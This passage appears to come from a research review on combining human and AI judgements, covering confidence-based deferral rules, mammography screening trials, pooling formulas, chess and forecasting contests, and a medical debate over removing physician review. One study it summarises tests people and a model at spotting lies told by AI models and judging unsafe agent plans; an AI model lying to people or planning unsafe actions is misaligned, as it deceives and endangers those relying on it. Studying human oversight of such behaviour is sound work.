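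| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% | AI |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | People |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | Rule: 89.3% correct |

People did worse on the low-confidence sentences than on the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Using people's answers on these sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct answer took roughly two hours of work. Using one worker per sentence would have taken less work but added only about one percentage point, based on a later round in which individual workers averaged 67.3% on the same 280 sentences.

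To choose the threshold, Jain and colleagues calculated the rule's accuracy at different settings. With the threshold at 1, people rate every sentence and accuracy is 80.6%. As the threshold is lowered, the AI rates the sentences on which its attempts agree, and accuracy rises. The rule outperforms the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74 and does best at around 0.62. Below that, people rate too few sentences to make much difference.

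Jain and colleagues scored the rule on the same sentences they had used to choose the threshold, so part of the gain may be luck. Luck probably does not explain all of it, because many other thresholds also worked. When they later collected new ratings and kept the threshold at 0.62, accuracy reached 90.3%. But the workers had become better at the task, and because the sentences were the same, the new ratings retested only the human part of the rule, not the AI part.

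The rule also missed most of the AI's mistakes, because a confidence rule can only catch errors the AI makes with low confidence. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of them, so no person would check those.

The information people receive with a case also matters. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made workers less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong. When groups of workers who saw only the quotations and search results decided the low-confidence sentences, the rule's accuracy rose to 91.3%,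 3.6 points above the AI alone. Some of those workers had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the rise. In the last round, with more practised workers, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

### When the cases change

A threshold chosen using past cases works well only if new cases resemble them. Suppose an updated AI gets 75% of those 280 sentences right, while people stay at 71.3%. Sending the sentences to people would then produce about ten fewer correct answers. Similarly, if a false story spreads across the web, the AI's searches may return it every time, so that all 50 attempts agree on the wrong answer and no sentence about the story reaches a person.

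*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, where it processed 9,266 live cases without influencing anyone's care. The AI's threshold needed recalibrating because the live data differed from the earlier test data.

A software update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. A clinic with a rule for mammograms that score 10 would apply the same rule to a different set of women after the update.

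An allocation rule can also prevent an organisation from collecting the evidence needed to correct it. If the AI decides every case where its confidence is high, nobody learns how people would have judged those cases. The organisation can avoid this by also sending a small random share of them to people.

### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how well people do. If a photograph is too blurred for the AI, it may be too blurred for a person, and deferring gains nothing. Conversely, an AI that is 90% sure should still defer if people are right 98% of the time on cases of that kind. The better rule is to defer whenever

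probability that the person is right > probability that the AI is right,

with both probabilities depending on the details of the case. Computer scientists call methods that estimate such a rule from data "learning to defer". Jain and colleagues trace them to papers by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

One approach trains two models, one to predict when the person will be right and one to predict when the AI will be. Another gives the AI an extra possible answer, "pass this to the person", and trains it to reduce the combined system's errors, so the AI can specialise in the cases it keeps. Both approaches need training data that includes the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer for each case. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows how fixed rules can fail without such data, and they suggest that any guarantee requires it. Most of these methods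 also assume that the person's skill is fixed, whereas the fact-checkers improved with practice.

A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave less encouraging results. It shares its corresponding author with the DeepMind work. The study used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with tasks that included spotting lies told by AI models, judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and checking facts. Groups of three online workers got 62.5% right and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3%. The workers were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a rule that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

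The researchers tried three kinds of rule: following whichever side was more confident, deferring when confidence fell below a threshold, and using two statistical models to predict which side would be right. Unlike in the fact-checking study, they fitted the rules on one set of questions and scored them on another, for 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test scores, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sides.

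That baseline is demanding, because an organisation would have to know beforehand whether people or the AI did better on each dataset. But the potential gain was more than ten points, and the rules captured almost none of it. Confidence was too weak a guide. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers measured the workers' confidence by the level of agreement within each group, which was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 64% of the time. Another rule had a second AI read the question and choose between the people's answer and the first AI's. It found more of the people's useful corrections, but it also replaced more of the first AI's correct answers.

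The fact-checking rule may have worked better because it covered only one kind of task and measured confidence from dozens of attempts. In the larger study, each fitted rule was applied to very different datasets, two of which were not used in the fitting. The fact-checking rule might also have done less well on new sentences. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why it worked better.

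### Breast screening

The largest trials of allocation rules are in breast screening, and most measure the effect of adding AI to human readers. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discuss any that either finds suspicious.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) included an AI-only comparison. The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1, and the rule has two thresholds. The AI classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on one set of German examinations so that the AI would clear only about 3% of the cancers and flag only about 2% of the normal examinations. They tested the rule on 82,851 examinations from two other screening sites.

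| Who decides | Cancers flagged | Normal examinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Two-threshold rule | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The rule found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than either the radiologist or the AI alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of normal examinations without a radiologist. Among 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, adding the radiologist to the AI would find about 0.3 more cancers and avoid about 30 false alarms. This is strong evidence that a threshold can carry over to new sites. But the AI was less accurate than the radiologist, so the study does not show that a weaker human can improve a stronger AI.

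Leibig and colleagues may have made the AI look weaker than it was by counting only cancers that screening had found. The AI could get no credit for catching a cancer that both radiologists had missed. The British study of Google's AI followed women for 39 months. Of the cancers found in that time, the AI had flagged 54.1% and the first radiologist 43.7%, though the AI cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). The two studies tested different AI systems, but whether the AI or the radiologist looks stronger may depend on whether researchers wait for missed cancers to appear.

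Leibig and colleagues also simulated the rule from old records, so no radiologist worked under it. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study. A later version of the system went into use in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from PRAIM, a study of that use covering 461,818 women at 12 sites.

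In PRAIM, radiologists made the final decision on every examination. The AI labelled some examinations "normal", and if a radiologist cleared one that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing the AI's label, so the two groups of women differed. The first two rates are statistically adjusted for this, and the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

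PRAIM had no AI-only arm, but its records show roughly what the radiologists added. In the AI-supported group, the AI labelled 154,891 examinations normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. At the recorded average of 39 seconds per reading, reading each of these examinations twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the AI-supported group would still have had a 16.7% higher detection rate and a 15% lower recall rate than the control group.

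The label may also have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI-supported group. This is only weak evidence of automation bias, because the cancers were few and the groups were not randomized.

The radiologists' contribution at the suspicious end of the scale is still unclear. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. By rejecting the other 1,156, they spared any healthy women needless tests but overrode a correct warning for any who develop cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check these outcomes after two to three years of follow-up.

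The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women to groups at random, so it avoids PRAIM's selection problem. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work in the AI-supported group.

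Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is how many cancers come to light between screening rounds, after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial had set out to do, but did not establish a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

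MASAI is good evidence that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work without making screening less effective. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial cannot show what people add to AI. The remaining radiologist might be catching many of the AI's errors, or almost none, or might even be rejecting its correct warnings. To find out, researchers would need to compare the AI-supported group's results with what the AI would have decided alone, and follow up the women on whom the two differed.

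### Pooling independent answers

Pooling can use a weaker judge's answer in every case, including those where the AI is confident. It therefore saves no labour, which Leibig and colleagues consider a major drawback in screening, but it can use small amounts of information that an allocation rule would discard.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined people's and machines' labels for images. They took 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and distorted each to four degrees. The 145 participants chose a category for each image and rated their confidence low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems gave a probability for every category. A statistical model learned how reliable people and machines were and how closely their scores correlated, then used both answers to calculate the most probable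 category.

The model treats each party as having a noisy score for every category, with the correct one tending to score higher. Let m be the strength of the machine's signal, meaning how far the correct category's score exceeds the others on average, relative to the noise. Let h be the same for the person and r the correlation between their scores. The paper's formula then implies that the best combination has a signal strength s, where

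s² = (h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²).

Subtracting the machine's own m² leaves

s² − m² = (h − rm)² / (1 − r²).

As with two sales forecasts, the potential gain is never negative, and it is zero only at one particular correlation, r = h/m.

Steyvers and colleagues set a demanding standard for success, requiring a person and a machine together to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In their data, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines. Suppose a machine is right on 80% of images and a person on 70%. With the correlations behind the paper's predictions (0.33 between person and machine, 0.71 between machines), the formula gives an accuracy of about 88% for the person and machine together and 85% for two such machines. If the person's accuracy were below about 57%, a second machine would be the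 better partner.

The results on real images agreed with this: some pairs of a person and a machine outperformed pairs of machines that were each more accurate than the person. The researchers tested this by repeatedly fitting the model on three quarters of the data and scoring it on the rest. This reduces the risk that the result came from overfitting, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other kinds of images. The person and the machine also needed fairly similar accuracy for their pair to do better. Including people's confidence ratings raised the pair's accuracy by about half a point on the clearest images and one point on the most distorted.

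The October 2026 study found a similar pattern with language models. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Perfect selection would have scored 78% to 79% for a model paired with people and 75% for the two models. People can therefore add value that a second AI does not, although the study's deferral rules failed to use it.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula that works for any number of judges. For a choice between options A and B, each judge's confidence counts as positive if they choose A and negative if they choose B. The formula multiplies each figure by a weight learned from past cases and adds the results, and a positive total means the decision is A.

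Suppose the AI's weight is 1 and the human's is 0.6. The AI chooses A with a confidence of 0.4, and the human chooses B with a confidence of 0.9. The total is 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, so the answer is B. The human's choice wins despite its lower weight because the human was much more confident than the AI.

Yáñez and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one abstract was genuine and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick the genuine one. The models did slightly better than the neuroscientists, yet adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. Adding a neuroscientist to a single model helped more than adding a second model. As in the image study, the researchers scored the formula on cases they had not used to fit it.

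When the formula ignored confidence and used only the judges' choices, teams with a neuroscientist no longer reliably outperformed teams of models. But on the most distorted of Steyvers and colleagues' images, adding a person to one or two machines helped whether or not the formula used confidence. With only two options, a weaker judge's vote adds little without their confidence, whereas with 16 categories even a wrong vote can help rule some out.

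The neuroscience experiment was run under conditions that made it easier for humans to add value. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models and used the set of abstracts on which the models' lead was smaller, because a much stronger model may leave too little for a person to add. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are far stronger. The experiment shows that a weaker expert can improve a slightly stronger AI, but the same neuroscientists might add much less to a model that rarely chooses the wrong abstract.

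## Chess and forecasting contests

The neuroscientists in Yáñez and colleagues' study improved the results of language models that were only slightly better than them. In chess and forecasting, people and machines have competed long enough to show what happens as an AI's lead grows. Chess computers overtook the best humans in the 1990s and kept improving, while AI forecasters have only just caught up with the best people.

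### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In the first advanced chess match, in León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. The computers seem to have narrowed the gap between the two players. But neither man played against a computer alone, so the match could not show whether people added anything to the machines.

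"Freestyle" tournaments were a better test, because people could enter with any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the best-known one in 2005 by running engines on three computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters with computers. They also finished ahead of the chess supercomputer Hydra, even though it beat the leading grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ that same year.

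According to *The Rise and Fall*, an online account of this kind of chess, people chose openings that suited their engines and decided which engine to follow when several disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. But a team with several engines might beat a single engine even if its people contributed little, and one tournament is not enough to separate the people's contribution from that of the extra engines.

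In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared far more games. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in 850 performances from freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by the average size of their errors.

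The second measure is probably closer to what decides games, and the teams and the computers scored about the same on it. Many of the computers had more thinking time than the teams, which may have hidden a human contribution. Regan also compared different events, with different engines and hardware, so the study cannot show what the people added to the engines they used.

### When engines no longer needed people

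Writers on AI often state that chess engines alone had overtaken human-engine teams by about 2017. They usually don't report who played whom, how many games they played or how many ended in draws. The date also varies. *AI in Chess* (2026), for example, says the era of human-engine teams ended in about 2014.

Draws make any such date hard to establish. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and commonly use engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Suppose a team draws 95% of its games against an engine, wins 3% and loses 2%. It would take about 3,900 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the team's advantage. A 50-game match would produce only two or three decisive games. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person could also improve an engine's moves without changing any results.

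People probably do add very little to today's best engines, but the main reason to think so is the size of the engines' lead. *AI in Chess* puts it at about 820 points on the Elo rating scale. The standard formula for a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

With d at 820, the best human would score about 0.9 points in 100 games. This figure is approximate because engines and people rarely play each other and their ratings come from separate pools. When such a player disagrees with the engine about a move, the player is almost always wrong.

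Two other features of chess make it safer to infer that people who lose to an engine have nothing to add to it. Both sides see the whole board, so the human has no private information. The goal is also exact, so nobody needs a person to judge whether the engine is pursuing the right thing. People were left mostly with managing the engines, which software can learn to do.

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 did not show that people had nothing to add. It won by a single point over six games, and amateurs with engines were still winning tournaments eight years later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes two decades of steady progress by chess programs after Deep Blue. This later progress, more than the victory, made human help unnecessary.

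### AI forecasters draw level

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for events such as elections and interest-rate changes. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". The table is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

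| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

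The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, has also been close. Humans came first and second in spring 2026 and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer competition unfinished, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with the company behind the bot that came third in spring.

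ForecastBench, another ongoing contest, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

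But the superforecasters had last given forecasts in 2024, so the organisers had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems answering different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the organisers acknowledge the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity, because the professionals and bots forecast in the same season.

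Combining people with AI is especially promising when the two are equally accurate. If two unbiased forecasters are equally accurate, a simple average of their forecasts has a lower expected squared error than either forecaster alone, unless their errors are identical. The professionals therefore very probably have potential added value for the bots, and the bots for them. How much depends on how similar their errors are.

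### Traders who improved a stronger AI

Researchers can use prediction markets to test whether a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one. Traders bet on whether an event will happen, and the price works as a probability. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) combined these prices with forecasts from an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

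| Questions | AI | Market price | Weighted combination | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 questions from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the questions from busy markets, the AI was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. On ForecastBench, the AI was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse. The ForecastBench result seems to support the argument that the weaker party has nothing to add.

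However, the AI scored 0.075 with the market price in its prompt and 0.085 without it. The traders were less accurate than the AI, but adding their price to the prompt reduced its error by about 12%. Averaging the resulting forecast with the same price did not help further. A weaker, largely human source therefore added value to a stronger AI, although some traders use AI themselves. The tests used past questions, and a small share of the AI's search results revealed later information, but the researchers' checks suggest that this made little difference to its accuracy.

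ForecastBench gives entrants the market price too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who just repeated the price would score 70.9, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that. The organisers' own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The price helped them, but like the knee radiologists, they would have done better by copying the answer they were given.

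The Cassi system performed on par with the superforecasters, and both scored above 70.9, but both had access to the price and could build on the work of human traders. A company that removed every human forecaster and trader would also lose the price, so these scores cannot show how well the AI would do without people.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a language model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, though that figure comes from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters evidently contributed something that neither the price nor the models of the time supplied. Systems that do their own research did somewhat better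 than the plain models. The paper's authors also develop forecasting systems.

Human forecasts have helped language models in other studies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which models became 17% to 28% more accurate after receiving the median human forecast. It also cites Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups, even though the people were individually less accurate than the models.

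Combining human and model predictions does not always improve them. In a contest to predict the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that no pairing of a human with a language model outperformed the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding weaker judges generally made the predictions worse. The researchers combined predictions made independently, so people and models had no chance to question each other's reasoning. Poorly chosen weights could also hide useful information.

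### Correlated errors and guaranteed gains

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder compared forecasts from GPT-5 models with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and found that the human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96. If the human and AI forecasts were equally accurate and unbiased, averaging them would reduce the squared error by only 2%.

That correlation may exaggerate how redundant people are. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, and the model's had 0.451. Both are far worse than answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Something unusual in the questions or the data probably pushed both sets of errors in the same direction.

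Luck also makes forecasters' errors look alike. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors match perfectly even though neither has made a mistake. Suppose luck contributes 0.100 to everyone's squared error, while the AI's own mistakes add 0.005 and the human's unrelated mistakes add 0.010. The human still adds value, even though the correlation between their total errors is 0.93. The best combination gives the human a weight of one third and removes a third of the AI's avoidable error. Total squared error falls only from 0.105 to about 0.103 because the luck remains.

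Byun and Wilder also ask what a forecaster can gain without knowing how good the AI is. If the forecaster knew exactly how the AI's answers related to the truth, any new information in them would be useful. Without that knowledge, the forecaster needs a rule that improves on their own judgement in every case they consider possible. For forecasts scored by squared error, and with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists only if

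γ < δ × N.

γ is the highest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. N is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that comes from error. If δ is 0.8 and N is 0.25, the errors' covariance must be below 0.2 for the condition to hold. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds as long as the AI's forecasts are somewhat informative.

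The guarantee is an improvement over the human alone, which is augmentation, not synergy. The same mathematics also applies with the roles reversed, when an organisation knows how good its AI is but is unsure about its staff. N then refers to the AI's forecasts. If only 5% of their variation is error, the limit on the covariance falls from 0.2 to 0.04. So as an AI improves, it becomes harder to be sure in advance that adding people will help, even if they still have something to contribute.

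A less accurate forecaster can also improve a combined forecast more. Byun and Wilder compared a model's predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments with human predictions that Hewitt and colleagues had collected. The human predictions were more accurate. Telling the model to reason against the obvious answer raised its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it also changed the correlation between its errors and people's from 0.22 to −0.34. The combined forecast's error fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for people's forecasts alone after statistical correction. Prompting rarely produces a negative correlation, however, so this is not yet a dependable method.

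Models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. At that level, averaging three equally accurate models reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would. People's errors may be less similar to a model's, as Steyvers and colleagues found with image labels, but that advantage could fade. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* cites work by Jeddi and colleagues suggesting that better models agree more closely with the human consensus and so add less to a mixed group.

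### Which tasks leave room for people

Chess and forecasting differ most clearly in the information available. A chess position contains everything relevant, whereas a forecaster may know a candidate's staff or notice a local dispute before any journalist reports it. Markets reward people for acting on such knowledge, which may be why traders improved an AI's forecasts even though the AI was more accurate than they were. But tournament forecasters mostly read the same public sources as the bots, and bots can read far more of them. De Neufville describes a bot that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If people's advantage comes only from finding public information, it may not last.

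How far AI can pull ahead also matters. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit set by unavoidable error. If they are right, human forecasters will not fall as far behind as chess players did, and the best combination of human and AI forecasts will still give substantial weight to the human ones. The 2026 results are consistent with this prediction, but also with the bots being about to pull ahead.

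The two contests therefore give only limited support to any general rule. The chess results suggest that the value humans add can fall to almost nothing when both sides have all the information, the goal is precisely defined and the AI is far stronger. But chess combines all three conditions, so its results don't show which matters most. The forecasting results show that people can help a somewhat stronger AI, but no forecasting contest has yet tested an AI whose lead over humans is as large as that of modern chess engines.

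Tournaments also leave out questions that are hard to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that its ability to make conditional forecasts remains unsettled. An example is how one party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result occurs, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the person or the AI was more accurate, or how much weight to give each.

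## Decisions to remove human review

An organisation may have to decide whether to keep its human reviewers even if it cannot tell how much weight to give their judgment. The most public dispute over such a decision is in medicine. In August 2026, *JAMA* published an opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla, who runs a medical AI company, and the investor Vinod Khosla. It argues that for the thinking part of medicine, AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI.

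### The case for AI alone

The argument does not rest on head-to-head comparisons alone. It has four steps:

1. AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
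3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.
4. Keeping a physician in place to correct the AI is therefore likely to make care worse.

Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

For the first step, they cite the AMIE and MAI-DxO studies (see "Head-to-head tests: what they measure and what they leave out") and several others described in Medical Economics. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Unlike most of the evidence, this trial involved real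 patients. But all these studies compare AI with physicians, so the studies can support only the first step.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is supported by the right kind of evidence. Emanuel and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis and the 2025 review of clinical studies, both of which found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone (see "Pooled results from many experiments"). They blame the losses partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. This agrees with the clinical datasets in which doctors rejected a stronger AI's correct answers far more often than they accepted its wrong ones.

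In an interview reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel added that the better an AI becomes, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. The arithmetic supports this. In the earlier example, where the human was right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, overrides corrected as many errors as they introduced if the human was 2.25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, that ratio would have to be about 250 for the same human.

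The second step therefore holds for the arrangement that most experiments tested, in which a person sees the AI's answer and has the last word. It is a good argument against letting physicians freely override a much stronger AI, but a weaker one against other uses of their judgement. Physicians have no chance to reject the AI's answer when they record observations for it to use, or when they independently decide the cases that an allocation rule sends them. The step also requires the AI to be consistently better, which an overall average cannot establish. At the Cedars-Sinai clinic, raters preferred the AI's advice by a wide margin for urinary symptoms but not for vaginal ones.

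The best-known evidence for the third step comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

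If deskilling is real, reviewers will catch fewer errors in future. But people probably lose a skill faster when they stop doing a task than when they do it with help, so removing reviewers would make deskilling worse. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI during power failures and cyberattacks. Deskilling also makes removal hard to reverse. If a hospital dismissed its reviewers in 2030 and found a serious fault in its AI in 2033, it might have nobody able to resume the work. And if the gap between AI and physicians widens partly because physicians get worse, patients don't benefit from that part of the increase.

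### The replies

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, is the argument's leading critic but accepts part of it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may hinder it when they intervene. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already warned against relying on doctors' vigilance to keep AI safe in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*.

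Wachter's main objection is that physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments. The analogy is a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then discovers that the doorman also hailed taxis, greeted guests and kept out intruders. Wachter expects patients to keep valuing the equivalent parts of a doctor's work. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public got poor results from chatbots, which Wachter cited as a sign that AI may need someone to collect the facts.

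Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the participants in that experiment were describing somebody else's symptoms. A person having the worst headache of their life would tell the AI so, whereas a participant might type that it was a bad headache. They also pointed to AMIE's interviewing and to the study by Zeltzer and colleagues, in which an AI questioned real patients and raters preferred its recommendations to the physicians'. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can only work with facts a doctor has prepared, but it is weaker evidence that the physicians made the AI's advice worse, because nobody recorded whether the physicians had read that advice (see "What past decisions reveal").

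They answered the doorman analogy by saying that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone. Doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, they noted, and between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age. They compared physician oversight to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they said kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

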